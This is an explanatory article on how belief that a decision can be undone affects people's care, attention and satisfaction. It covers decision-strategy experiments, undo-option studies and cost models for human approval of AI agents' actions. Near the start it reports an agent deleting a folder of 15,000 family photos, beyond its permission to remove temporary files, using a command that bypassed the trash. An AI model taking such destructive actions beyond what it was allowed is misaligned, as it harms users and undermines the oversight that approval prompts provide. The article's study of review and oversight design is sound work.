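# How perceived reversibility affects the care people take in deciding and approving

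## When an undo option justifies less care, and when it does not

Perceived reversibility is the extent to which a person making a decision believes it can be undone, whether or not it can. Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments on how this belief affects the effort people put into deciding and how they feel about the result, and computing researchers have studied how an undo function changes the way people use software. The same question now arises with AI agents, which use tools to take actions such as editing files, sending email or making payments. Before taking an action, many agents show an approval prompt and wait for a person to allow or refuse that one action. If that person thinks the action is easy to reverse, they have a reason, sometimes a good one, to read the prompt less closely.

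In February 2026 Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude Cowork, an agent that works on the files on a user's own computer, to organise his wife's desktop. He gave it permission to delete temporary office files. According to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, the agent deleted a folder of more than 15,000 family photos. It used a command that bypasses the trash, where deleted files usually stay, and neither Apple's backup program nor ordinary disk recovery brought the photos back. Apple's support staff then pointed Davidov to a feature of iCloud, Apple's online storage, that keeps deleted files for 30 days, a period confirmed in Apple's *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com*. He was also lucky to learn of the loss early. Landymore, in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, quotes a message in which the agent disclosed that its script had deleted the photo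 folder by mistake. If nobody had noticed the loss for five weeks, it would have been too late to recover the photos from iCloud, the last remaining option.

An action is reversible if someone can remove its effects afterwards, with acceptable effort and expense and in the time available. That time is the undo window, which was 30 days in Davidov's case. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which classifies agents' actions by how far recovery is possible, sets stricter conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever acts must already be able to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. A sent email fails the last condition even if the sender later deletes it. Perceived reversibility can differ from actual reversibility, for instance when a label is wrong or applies to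 only one way of taking the action. Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting company Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explained that until April 2026 customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in its dashboard, but no undo window if an agent made the same deletion through its programming interface.

An undo option can affect care before a decision, attention after it, and satisfaction with it, but it may not affect all three in the same way. Scrutiny here means the checking a reviewer does before approval, which researchers measure by time spent, details opened or planted errors caught. For Davidov, scrutiny would have meant looking at which folder the command named. Attention means continuing to watch the results while there is still time to act on them. People can be satisfied with a choice they barely examined, so a finding about satisfaction is weak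 evidence about scrutiny. A drop in scrutiny does harm only if nothing later makes up for it.

### The case for lighter checks

The best-known argument for spending less effort on reversible decisions comes from Jeff Bezos, then chief executive of Amazon. In his shareholder letter for 2015, he called decisions that cannot be reversed one-way doors, or Type 1, and said they call for slow deliberation and wide consultation. He thought most decisions are two-way doors, or Type 2, which individuals or small groups with good judgment should make quickly. He worried that growing companies apply the slow procedure to nearly everything, and so become slow and timid and run too few experiments. On this view, besides taking the reviewer's time, a check delays decisions and leaves some ideas untried.

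In a footnote on the opposite mistake, Bezos wrote that companies that habitually treat one-way doors as two-way doors die out before they get large, though he acknowledged that survivorship bias probably plays a part. He offered no data for either claim, but the footnote implies that this mistake does much more harm than the other, and that classifying decisions deserves some care. In his next Amazon letter, he suggested making most decisions with about 70% of the information one would like to have. He added that people who decide this early must be good at recognising and correcting bad decisions quickly, and his whole argument for speed depends on that ability.

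For AI agents the argument looks strong at first sight, because irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, meaning single uses of a tool by an agent, from the company's public programming interface. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. A rule that gave every call the same review would spend almost all of the reviewers' effort on actions that somebody could take back, or that changed nothing to begin with. (The estimate has soft edges: Anthropic's own model did the classifying, one call at a time, and 0.8% of that sample is still about 8,000 actions.)

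Reviewing everything can also make the reviews worse. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that constant approval requests cause habituation, in which people pay less attention to a message as it is repeated. They propose concentrating human attention before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, and when an action affects people other than the user. If they are right, skipping the approval prompt for a harmless file edit helps the reviewer stay attentive when a payment needs approval.

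### When a check pays

A small model makes the trade-off explicit. Let p be the chance that a proposed action is bad, d the chance that a check catches a bad action, H the expected harm if a bad action goes through, and c the cost of checking. A check pays when

p × d × H > c.

An undo option works on H. Let q be the chance that somebody notices the error and undoes it in time, u the cost of undoing it, and L the full loss if nobody does. Then

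H = q × u + (1 − q) × L.

Suppose 2% of an agent's proposed actions are bad, a check catches half of those, the full loss from a bad action is $5,000, undoing one costs $50, and a check costs $5 of somebody's time. Without an undo option, H is the full loss, and a check is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $50, ten times its cost. The table shows how undo changes this, first with the same loss and cost of undoing, then with each raised.

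| Situation | Harm from a bad action (H) | Value of a check | Worth $5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No undo | $5,000 | $50 | Yes |
| Undo succeeds 95% of the time | $297.50 | about $3 | No |
| Undo succeeds 60% of the time | $2,030 | about $20 | Yes |
| 95%, but the full loss is $50,000 | $2,547.50 | about $25 | Yes |
| 95%, but undoing costs $1,000 | $1,200 | $12 | Yes |

In the basic example, the break-even point is a q of about 91%, so an undo that works 80% of the time does not justify skipping the check. If the full loss is $50,000, the break-even point rises above 99%, which supports Waghmare and Sufi's refusal to treat reversibility as a substitute for severity. If undoing costs more than $500, the check is worthwhile even when the undo never fails.

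Reviewers act on their own estimate of q, so one who puts it at 95% when it is really 60% will skip the check every time, saving $5 but giving up about $20 of protection. The example simplifies by treating d as the same for every kind of error. The check is worth less than the table shows if it mostly catches glaring errors that somebody would spot afterwards anyway, and more if it catches errors that would otherwise stay hidden, such as one altered figure in a long spreadsheet.

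### Somebody has to notice

Most of the difficulty comes from q, which is easy to mistake for a property of the software. A trash folder or a backup can reverse an error only if someone notices the error before the undo window closes.

Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter on running large services, describes a study of 19 data recovery efforts at the company. The hardest cases involved low-grade corruption or deletion discovered weeks or months after the faulty software was released. People soon notice that an entire database is empty, but a gradual loss may take days to reach the right person. Late discovery also raises u, because engineers must go back to an older copy and merge it with everything that has happened since. Waghmare and Sufi saw this on a small scale in their file tests, where restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased legitimate edits that somebody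 else had made in the meantime.

Noticing a mistake promptly does not guarantee recovery either. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, meant to clear the database directory on a secondary server but ran the deletion on the primary one. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) records that the engineer stopped it within a second or two, after about 300 GB had been deleted. The company's daily backups had been failing because of a mismatch between software versions, and nobody knew because the mail system had rejected the warning emails. GitLab restored the service from a snapshot that an engineer had happened to take for a test some six hours before the deletion. Copying the data back took around 18 hours, and GitLab still lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts. In the model's terms, the staff had believed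 that q was high and u was low, and were wrong about both.

AI agents add a further difficulty because a bad action may leave a result that looks fine. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors, and that people need to assess what an agent is doing while it runs. If so, a glance at the finished work gives a lower q than most users would guess.

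Undo postpones checking but does not remove the need for it. Shi and DiFranzo, writing about system design, likewise argue that when people stop supervising each step, somebody must still validate the result and repair the damage. In the model's example, a later review that raised q from 60% to 95% would cut the expected loss from an unchecked action from about $41 to about $6. The review would be worth up to $35 per action, more than the check before approval, and one sitting might cover a whole day's actions. This is probably the best reason to build an undo option, but only people who do the later review benefit. Somebody who skips the check because of the undo option, and then never reviews the result, has a q close to zero for any error that isn't obvious, and faces an expected loss near $100 per action.

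Anthropic interprets usage data from Claude Code, its coding agent, as showing that users shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) to around 9%. Anthropic's interpretation is plausible, but the figures compare users by experience, not by whether they believed they could undo the agent's actions. Many interruptions also happened for reasons other than catching a bad action. In 17% of them the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

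### Risk compensation

Risk compensation means taking less care because a safeguard seems to limit the harm. The idea goes back to the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that American car safety rules achieved nothing overall because people drove safer cars less carefully. *Give PrEP a chance*, a critique of the concept in HIV prevention, notes that later work found his results were wrong. It also distinguishes risk compensation, in which a person still cares about the risk but sees it as smaller, from disinhibition, in which a person stops caring about it, for example when drunk.

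The evidence that people behave this way is mixed. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) had participants wear an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap, and told them only that it was an eye tracker. The helmet group took more risks in a laboratory task, although a helmet could not have protected them from any of those risks. If that carries over to software, a visible undo button might make people less careful even with actions it cannot undo, but one laboratory result is weak evidence for this. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* surveys studies on real roads, which had conflicting results. One found that helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed, and another found that men rode faster with a helmet but women did not.

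*Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Millest, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence for or against risk compensation. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people kept less distance from someone in a face covering, but in 5 of 6 field experiments they kept the same distance or more. Laboratory results on undo deserve some caution because they, too, may differ from what people do in the field.

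Risk compensation, where it occurs, is not always a mistake. In the worked example, a reviewer who stops checking because undo succeeds 95% of the time is right to do so. If undo succeeds between about 51% and 91% of the time, dropping the check is an error, but expected harm is still lower than with a careful reviewer and no undo. At about 51% the two are equal because the lost care cancels the whole benefit of undo, which is what Peltzman concluded about the car safety rules. Below that point, expected harm is higher than if the undo option had never existed. These thresholds assume that the reviewer stops checking entirely. A reviewer who only checks fewer actions would do better than one who stops entirely, as long as undo succeeds less than about 91% of the time. Above that, the remaining checks are not worth making.

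## The 1970s experiments on how much analysis people give a decision

The cost model in the last section shows when a check is worth making. In the 1970s, psychologists at the University of Washington argued that people already do a rough version of this calculation when they choose how much thought to give a decision. Beach and Mitchell (1978), in *A Contingency Model for the Selection of Decision Strategies*, proposed that people look for the way of deciding that takes the least investment and still gives a satisfactory answer. That choice depends on the problem, the circumstances and the person.

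The model sorts decision strategies into three groups. Nonanalytic strategies include tossing a coin, following habit and applying a proverb. With an unaided-analytic strategy, a person thinks through the options without tools, for instance by imagining how each would turn out. Aided-analytic strategies, such as drawing a decision tree, need pen and paper or a computer, and usually some training.

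Some features of a problem, such as complexity and unfamiliarity, make any given strategy less likely to work. Irreversibility, importance and accountability instead make it more valuable to be right, so the decision is worth more effort.

### Why a permanent decision should get more thought

Christensen-Szalanski and Beach (1977), in *A Mechanism for Decision Strategy Selection and Some Implications*, expressed the choice of strategy as a sum. Let P be the chance that a strategy leads to the right decision, R the value of a right decision, W the value of a wrong one (often negative), and E the cost of using the strategy in time, effort and money. The person should pick the strategy with the largest

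P × R + (1 − P) × W − E.

The wider the gap between R and W, the more an extra point of accuracy is worth, and the more effort a person should put into gaining it. An undo option narrows the gap because it reduces the harm a wrong decision does.

Suppose a person can choose among three strategies, and a right decision involves no loss beyond the effort of making it. The last three columns of the table show the expected loss from mistakes plus the effort.

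| Strategy | Chance of being right | Cost of effort | A mistake costs $2,000 | A mistake costs $1,000 | Undo cuts it to $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 60% | $10 | $810 | $410 | $90 |
| Imagining the outcomes | 75% | $60 | $560 | $310 | $110 |
| Formal analysis | 85% | $200 | $500 | $350 | $230 |

The formal analysis is cheapest overall when a mistake costs $2,000, but the rule of thumb is cheapest when being able to undo the mistake reduces its cost to $200.

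Christensen-Szalanski and Beach compared two ways of paying for a decision. One employer offers $1,000 for a correct decision and nothing for an incorrect one. Another offers a $500 salary plus $500 if the decision is correct. Both pay $1,000 for a correct decision, but only half of the second employer's pay depends on being correct, so that employer should expect less careful work. An undo option resembles the guaranteed salary because it also reduces how much depends on deciding correctly.

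They did not think that people consciously carry out these computations, and they named several conditions under which higher stakes would not produce more analysis. A deadline can rule out elaborate strategies. Someone already using the best strategy that fits the time available cannot do more when the stakes rise further. Fatigue makes every strategy harder, which pushes people towards simpler ones. People must also believe that more analysis gives better answers, which Christensen-Szalanski and Beach called arguable. They gave the example of judging a work of art, where some people trust a first impression over cold analysis. If a reviewer thinks a quick look catches as much as a long one, learning that the action is permanent gives them no reason to look longer.

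### What people did when they could not change their minds

McAllister, Mitchell and Beach tested the model in three experiments published in 1979. According to Marcy (1990), in *Accountability of the Decision Maker*, participants acted as decision makers in an organisation, and some could change their decision afterwards while others could not. The experimenters also varied how much the decision affected the organisation's profitability, as a measure of its importance. To vary accountability, they either gave participants sole responsibility or had them send a recommendation to a committee that would make the final decision. The available strategies ranged from simple to analytic, and the more analytic ones had a higher stated chance of giving the correct answer.

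When the decision was irreversible, participants in the first experiment chose more analytic strategies, and those in the second actually used more analytic strategies to reach their decisions. The second result is stronger evidence, because picking a laborious method from a list takes no more work than picking an easy one. Participants also felt more pressure to be correct when they could not change the decision, and rated the task as more important.

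Two features of the design limit what follows from this. First, the experimenters stated each strategy's chance of success, so they tested whether people will put in more effort for accuracy they know they are getting. Outside a laboratory, people seldom know this. The second feature, the committee, is a harder problem. A participant who only makes a recommendation is less accountable, but someone else can also still correct the error. Part of the apparent effect of accountability may therefore be an effect of reversibility.

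### How much irreversibility counts beside importance and accountability

*The Effect of Decision Task Characteristics on Decision Behavior* (Huffman, 1978) reports three more experiments from the same research programme. In all three, participants gave ratings and did not have to carry out a strategy.

For the pilot, Huffman paid 40 psychology and business students to read eight scenarios in which invented firms faced ordinary decisions, such as whether to move to a new office or which of two employees to lay off. In the reversible versions, the decision was temporary and the student could change it later. In the others, the company had to keep to it. On 100-point scales, students rated the time needed about 9 points higher for irreversible decisions, the effort 7 points higher and the analysis 5 points higher. The importance of the decision had slightly larger effects on effort and analysis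 and about the same effect on time. Huffman reported no such effect for accountability.

However, reversibility made no significant difference to the students' answers when she asked how appropriate each strategy was. Her conversations with them suggested that one reason was that many considered a rule of thumb improper for any business decision, until she suggested rules that fitted the scenarios. The students may have felt that a permanent decision deserves more work but not had a different method in mind for it.

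In her second experiment, Huffman replaced the stories with 64 bare descriptions. Each stated whether a problem was familiar, complex, irreversible, important and so on, and whether an imaginary decision maker had used a formal or an informal strategy. Fifty business students at the University of Hawaii read all 64 and rated how much it mattered to be correct, how likely the decision maker was to be correct, how many resources the strategy took and how appropriate it was. In the third experiment, 50 other students divided 100 points among irreversibility, importance and accountability to show how much each should count.

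The table shows these results alongside an earlier one that Huffman quotes from McAllister's doctoral dissertation, which also tested the three factors. The percentages estimate how much of the variation in people's ratings each factor explained.

| Measure | Irreversibility | Importance | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| How demanding the situation seemed (McAllister) | 10% | 15% | 17% |
| How much it mattered to be correct (Huffman, second experiment) | 6% | 18% | 18% |
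| Points out of 100 (Huffman, third experiment) | about 32 | about 33 | about 34 |

Irreversibility comes last on every measure, though in the third experiment the differences were too small to be statistically significant. Huffman took the near-equal split as roughly consistent with her second experiment. That seems generous, because in the second experiment importance and accountability each explained three times as much of the variation in how much it mattered to be correct as irreversibility did. Students with no strong view would also probably divide 100 points about evenly among three items. Either way, people's own reports are a poor guide to how much irreversibility affects them.

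Huffman also contrasted McAllister's 10% with a figure of practically zero from her second experiment, but that comparison understates the effect. The zero is the effect on students' average rating of how appropriate the formal and informal strategies were. If irreversibility makes a formal strategy seem more suitable and an informal one less so, the two changes cancel out in that average. The gap between the two ratings is a better measure. For irreversible decisions, students rated the formal strategy 2.9 points higher than the informal one on a scale spanning about 20 points, and Huffman's figures imply that the gap almost disappeared when the decision was reversible.

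The students thought that a permanent decision calls for a more formal method, but they gave much more weight to how complicated the problem was. On this measure, complexity explained more than eight times as much variation as irreversibility did. Irreversibility explained about half as much as importance and four-fifths as much as accountability.

All these figures come from people who knew whether the decision was reversible because the experimenter had told them, but someone approving an agent's action often has to guess. The students' ratings may also be a poor guide to how people make such decisions when it is their job. Two of McAllister's studies used full-time managers, and Huffman notes that both gave stronger results than McAllister's third study, which used undergraduates.

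### Accountability

In Christensen-Szalanski and Beach's formula, accountability works by making a wrong decision more painful, for example through a fine or social scorn. They expected a wrong decision to be less painful if an employer gave the decision to a loosely knit group, where blame is diffuse, and predicted that the group would choose strategies that take less effort and are less accurate.

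An undo option therefore reduces the incentive to take care, while accountability increases it, and the two affect different parts of the loss from a mistake. Restoring a deleted folder removes most of the material damage but not the need to explain the deletion to the folder's owner. Huffman's second experiment partly supports this distinction, because accountability raised the value students put on being correct by nearly the same amount whether or not the decision was reversible. The two factors did interact, but the interaction explained less than 1% of the variation. If behaviour follows these ratings, a reviewer who has to answer for mistakes will still have some reason to check even when undo is easy.

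Later studies of what people actually do are less encouraging. Marcy reviewed several before running his own. The favourable evidence includes a 1984 experiment on persuasion by Petty and Cacioppo. People who believed a decision would affect them personally thought about the quality of the arguments, while people who expected no consequences were swayed by the number.

In 1988, Billings and Scherer recorded the information people looked up before making a choice. They told one group that their decisions would help select resident assistants for university housing, and that they would learn how they had done compared with others. They told the other group that the subject matter was incidental. The groups' searches did not differ overall. Billings and Scherer attributed this to a weak manipulation, since both groups had considered the task important.

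Marcy's own experiment concerned decisions about which employees to dismiss. He separated accountability to oneself from accountability to others, which Billings and Scherer had combined, and recorded how participants searched for information on a computer. Neither kind had a significant overall effect on the search, but the form of the question did. Compared with participants who had to choose among the employees, those who had to rate them searched more as people do when they weigh strengths against weaknesses. Marcy also found signs that the two kinds of accountability affect search differently, depending on whether people are rating or choosing.

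These two null results matter because looking up information is closer to scrutiny than rating a strategy is. They do not show that accountability has no effect, and in McAllister, Mitchell and Beach's second experiment people used more analytic strategies when they alone were responsible. But telling reviewers they are responsible may not make them open more details. Hall (2015), a review of research on accountability, described the field as still at an early stage.

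### Doubts about the cost-benefit account

Time pressure affects people much as the model predicts. Marcy describes a 1980 experiment in which Christensen-Szalanski asked people to analyse business cases. Those with little time were less confident in their answers and said they would have preferred a more complex strategy than the one they used. Those with more time were content with their strategy. A reviewer in a hurry may likewise skip a closer look that they know an action deserves.

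In *Contingent Decision Behavior*, Payne (1982) reviewed research on how people adapt their decisions to the task and found strong support for the cost-benefit view in studies of complexity. People tend to weigh good points against bad when they have two options, but when they have many, they save effort by eliminating options that fail on one or two points. In one of Payne's own experiments, 17 of 18 participants made this shift, and in another, 14 of 25 did.

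Payne also reported a finding that counts against the effort-saving explanation. When people choose between two gambles, they often take the one with the better chance of winning, yet they offer to pay more for the one with the larger prize. If this inconsistency came from saving effort, higher stakes should reduce it, but the economists Grether and Plott raised the incentives in 1979 and found no reduction. Payne described a rival explanation from Tversky and Kahneman, who compared such effects to perceptual illusions and held that people are normally unaware of them. More effort does little to correct an error that a person cannot see, so a warning that an action is permanent may leave some kinds of mistake untouched even if it makes a reviewer work harder.

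Little of this later work isolates reversibility. *Contingent decision-making in recruitment, job search and job choice*, a dissertation that applied the contingency model to job applicants, varied reversibility only together with the size of the outcomes, the costs of the decision and its possible effects on the rest of the applicant's life. This design can test whether people decide differently when a job matters more to them, but it cannot separate the effect of being able to leave the job from the effect of the other stakes.

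## The photography students who could swap their prints

The 1970s experiments concerned the work people put into a decision, but psychologists later took more interest in how people feel afterwards. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) compared Harvard students who could change a choice after making it with students who could not. Those who could not change their choice liked it more. Students asked to predict their feelings expected no such difference, and most people preferred to be able to change their minds.

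Psychologists call the prediction of one's own feelings affective forecasting. According to *Misestimation of Future Feelings*, people commonly overestimate how much events will affect their emotions, though accuracy varies a lot. Gilbert and Ebert traced one kind of error to what they called the psychological immune system, the ways people come to see a disappointing outcome in a better light. In an earlier experiment, people who received unflattering feedback about their personality were less upset if it came from a computer than from a clinician, presumably because a machine's opinion is easier to dismiss. People who only predicted their reaction expected to be equally upset either way.

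On this account, people first try to change an outcome they dislike, and change their view of it only if that fails. Someone who can't return a cramped sports car focuses on what they like about it, while a buyer who still can has a reason to keep noticing how small it is. That buyer may go on noticing after the return period ends. If people don't foresee this, they will ask for the option to change their minds without realising it may make them less content.

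### The print study

For Study 1, 64 undergraduates joined a free photography course. Each took 12 personally meaningful pictures of their time at Harvard and learned to print two of them in a darkroom. They rated on a 17-point scale how much they preferred one print to the other. The experimenter then asked each student to give up one print, supposedly for the course's files in England. She told some students that she would keep it for a few days and phone them before posting it, in case they wanted to swap. She told the others that it was leaving straight away and they could not change their minds.

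Some students then predicted what their preference would be four days later. Others reported their actual preference twice by email, on average about 3 and 11 days after the darkroom session. Gilbert and Ebert excluded nine students, including the only one who swapped prints and six who returned the first questionnaire after the deadline for swapping. That left 30 students who made predictions (17 with a final choice, 13 with a changeable one) and 25 who reported their feelings (13 and 12, respectively).

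Students whose choice was final came to prefer the print they had kept by about 1.3 points more than at the start, while the preference of those who could swap shrank by 1.3 to 1.8 points. The students making predictions had not expected the chance to swap to matter. After 3 days the two groups differed significantly in how much they had changed (F(1, 22) = 5.68, p = .03, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the chance to swap had no effect). After 11 days, about six days after the chance to swap had ended, the difference fell just short of significance (F(1, 23) = 4.05, p = .06). Because the scale compared the two prints, students who could swap may have warmed to the print they gave up rather than come to dislike their own.

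Gilbert and Ebert acknowledged a weakness in the study. Students knew before choosing whether the choice was final, and the experimenter told those with a final choice to take their time. Those students may have liked their prints more because they chose them more carefully.

### The poster study

Study 2a removed this problem by keeping the rule secret until the students had chosen. Sixty students ranked nine art posters, and the experimenter offered each of them a choice between spare copies of the posters they had ranked third and fourth. After they picked one, she told them either that they could exchange it at any time in the next month or that the choice was final. Then 31 students predicted how they would rank the posters 15 minutes later, while the other 29 wrote about the posters for 15 minutes and ranked them again.

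Among the 14 students with a final choice, the chosen poster rose by an average of 0.71 places (t(13) = 2.32, p = .04). Among the 15 who could exchange it, it barely changed, falling by 0.07 places (t(14) = 0.31, p = .76). The difference between the groups was only just significant (F(1, 27) = 4.29, p = .05). Again, the students making predictions expected changeability to have no effect.

Johansson et al. (2013) describe a statistical objection to experiments of this kind. A ranking measures people's preferences imperfectly, and a choice reveals a little more about them, so a poster that someone picks will tend to rise in the next ranking even if the person's feelings have not changed. The first rankings were evidently rough, since 12 of the 29 students took the poster they had ranked lower. But the experimenter assigned students to the two groups at random after they had chosen, so the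 objection applies equally to both groups and does not explain the difference between them. It is less clear that a final choice made students like their poster more, since some of the rise might have happened anyway, and the chance to exchange might have held it back in the other group.

In Study 2b, Gilbert and Ebert described the two versions of the poster experiment to 89 students outside campus dining halls and asked which they would rather take part in. About 66% preferred the version that let them change their minds (Z = 3.07, p = .002), and 84% thought the average student would. That version had left people less pleased with their poster. According to *Misremembered Forecasts*, experience may not correct such errors, in part because people misremember what they predicted.

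Gilbert and Ebert pointed out that preferring a changeable decision is not always a mistake. Being able to change a decision can be very valuable when the consequences are hard to foresee, and some people simply enjoy having the option. A student can see nearly everything that matters about a poster before choosing it, but someone approving an agent's action often can't see as much beforehand, so the ability to reverse it may easily be worth some loss of contentment.

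### How carefully the students chose

Neither experiment measured care, since Gilbert and Ebert did not time the choices or record how closely students compared the pictures. In the poster study, changeability could not have affected how carefully students chose, because they learned about it too late. In the print study it could have, and the University of Washington psychologists would have predicted that students would look harder at the prints when the choice was final. But even a recorded difference would have been hard to interpret, because only one group heard that it could take its time.

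The studies also provide little evidence about attention after the decision. If Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is right, people who can still change a decision keep looking for faults in it. This would make them less satisfied but more likely to catch a mistake while they can still undo it, so a low satisfaction score could be a good sign in a reviewer. The print study does not support the idea that they think about the choice more. Students who could swap gave an average rating of 5.45 on a 9-point scale for how much they had thought about the prints since the darkroom session, compared with 5.25 for those who could not. Such self-reports are a crude measure, and researchers in Amsterdam examined people's thoughts more directly in *Reversible decisions* (2013).

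### Paying to keep doors open

Participants in Study 2b gave up nothing by stating a preference. Shin and Ariely (2004, *Keeping Doors Open*) measured what people would give up to stop options from disappearing. They used a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room. In the first experiment, players had 100 clicks. A click inside a room paid a small random sum, averaging 3 cents in every room, and moving to another room used up a click without paying anything. For some players, all the doors stayed available. For others, each click shrank the doors to the rooms they were not in, and a door they ignored for 15 clicks vanished for good. Clicking on a shrinking door restored it to full size.

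The 157 players switched rooms an average of 16.70 times when doors could vanish and 7.47 times when they could not (p < .001). Every room paid the same on average, so the best plan was to stay in one. Players earned 14% less than that plan would have paid when doors could vanish, and 8% less when they could not. Some of this loss was reasonable, because players had to try the rooms to find out what they paid.

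Shin and Ariely therefore told some of the 105 players in the second experiment that the averages were equal, and gave others a practice round. Both groups switched somewhat less than players given neither, but the threat of losing a door still increased their switching about as much. The threat also led players to enter a room, click once and go back more often. These visits were rare (0.36 per player with the threat and 0.07 without it), but each used three clicks to get one new payoff. Players were busier without learning much more, which is a reason to be careful about using clicks to measure scrutiny.

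In the third experiment, with 86 players, some also paid 3 cents for each switch. Counting players with and without the fee, they still switched an average of 13.26 times when doors could vanish and 5.36 times when they could not. Shin and Ariely wrote that the fee doubled the cost of a switch, but the payoffs they list for this experiment average 10 cents a click, so the fee would raise the cost by only 30%.

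The fourth experiment comes closest to testing an undo button. Some of its 91 players could press a button to bring back a vanished door, for a price they knew in advance.

| What happened to neglected doors | Average number of switches |
|---|---|
| They stayed open | 6.06 |
| They vanished for good | 12.76 |
| They vanished, but players could restore them free | 10.38 |
| They vanished, and restoring one cost 6 cents | 13.00 |
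| They vanished, and restoring one cost 30 cents | 12.12 |

A door that a player can restore for free is as useful as one that never closes, yet players with this option switched significantly more than those whose doors stayed open (p = .016). Shin and Ariely concluded that people were mainly avoiding the unpleasantness of losing an option, and that a wish for flexibility mattered less. The table suggests a more cautious conclusion, because free restoration removed about a third of the extra switching, and the comparison, with 42 players, was too small to distinguish a reduction of this size from none.

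This suggests that knowing a loss is reversible doesn't always make people relax. These players had been told they could undo the loss at no cost, and many still paid to prevent it. However, they only had to click to protect an option, and checking a proposed action for errors takes more effort.

Whether people keep options open also depends on their circumstances. Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, extended this kind of game and found that players were highly sensitive to small differences in payoff and to what they expected of their environment. They argued that looking for alternatives makes sense where rewards run out, and letting them go makes sense where rewards grow the longer one stays.

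### Later tests of the satisfaction effect

Gilbert and Ebert's evidence about actual feelings comes from 54 students. *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* (2016), a review of the research that followed, describes earlier work as having shown "unequivocally" that reversible decisions leave people less satisfied. That seems too strong. Several experiments have found the effect with other tasks, but there appears to be no preregistered direct replication, and no outright failure to replicate either.

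*Decision Reversibility and Satisfaction* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2022) tested the question with a decision that resembles office work. In the study, 130 graduate students of human resource management in Shanghai chose the best of three job candidates from three-page résumés. Some could revise their choice before the end of the session, though only three did, and the others could not. Satisfaction fell over the session among those who could revise, and the two groups diverged sharply (F(1, 128) = 117.06, p < .01).

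The size of this effect calls for some caution. By the papers' figures, it accounts for about 49% of the relevant variation in Shanghai, compared with about 20% in the print study and 14% in the poster study. Just before the final rating, Li and colleagues asked everyone how often they thought they would have done better with another candidate, which may have unsettled those who could still act on the answer. Also, half of the satisfaction score was a rating of how confident people were that the candidate was competent. A lower score may therefore partly reflect doubt about whether the choice was right, and a reviewer with such doubts might do well to look again.

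The kind of decision may matter too. Ang, Liu and Davvetas (2020), in *Reversibility*, report two studies in which being able to reverse a choice lowered satisfaction when people chose on quality, but had a weaker effect when they chose on taste. This fits the hiring task well but the original experiments less well, since a preference between two photographs or posters is largely a matter of taste.

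Mental workload may also matter. In an experiment in *Spoilt for choice* (Hafner, White and Handley, 2012), people chose a drawing implement and used it. Those who expected to be able to change their choice thought more about how things might have gone otherwise, but only when they were not also doing a demanding mental task. A busy reviewer may not have these second thoughts, whether or not they would have been useful.

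Feeling that a decision is closed may be enough to make people more satisfied with it, even when nothing has made it permanent. In a doctoral thesis at London Business School, Gu reported five studies in which physical acts that suggest closure, such as covering something up or turning one's back on it, made people more satisfied with difficult choices.

### People who want the best option

The clearest evidence that people differ comes from Rebecca Shiner, a psychologist at Colgate University, who repeated the poster experiment in 2015. She used a questionnaire to separate maximizers, who search at length for the best option, from satisficers, who settle for a good enough one. According to SBS's *Knowing how you decide is as important as the decision*, 258 students took part. Satisficers were happier with a final choice, as Gilbert and Ebert would expect, but maximizers were happier when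 they could change their minds. If this difference is real, the average effect in any study depends partly on its mix of maximizers and satisficers.

Shiner also described the two versions of the experiment to a second group of students and asked which they preferred. Most, especially maximizers, chose the reversible one. SBS reports that the most extreme maximizers tended to be happier with a final decision, whereas the Association for Psychological Science's *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset* reports that some of them preferred a final decision as a way of coping with anxiety about deciding. The second account fits better because Shiner asked these students only about their preferences.

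Shiner cautioned that the pattern might not hold for decisions more important than choosing a free poster. Data from real purchases at least suggest that maximizers find choosing harder. *Maximizers Abandon More Before Decisions, Regret More After Decisions* (2025) used 2022 records from Taobao, China's largest online shopping platform. It found that maximizers gave up more before deciding, had more regrets afterwards, and searched more for the best option when they decided a second time.

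## What people go on thinking about after a changeable decision

Gilbert and Ebert measured how much people liked what they had chosen, and inferred their thoughts from this. Lottie Bullens, Frenk van Harreveld and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam tried to observe the thoughts directly. Their experiments suggest that people keep thinking about a decision longer if they can still change it than if it is final. This seems to contradict the contingency model of the 1970s, which predicts that people put less thought into decisions they can change. The two can both be right if people think less before choosing and more afterwards, but the later thinking makes up for the lost care only if it helps them catch mistakes.

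### A decision as unfinished business

Bullens and van Harreveld reported their first two experiments, with Jens Förster, in *Keeping one's options open* (2011). They started from research on goals, which had found that thoughts related to a goal come to mind easily while the goal is unmet and fade once the person reaches it. If a decision works like a goal, it stays incomplete until the person can no longer change it.

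The first experiment concerned accessibility, or how readily an idea comes to mind. Psychologists usually infer it from small differences in response time, since people respond faster to a word when they already have something related in mind. While people could still change their decision, ideas connected with deciding were more accessible than neutral ones.

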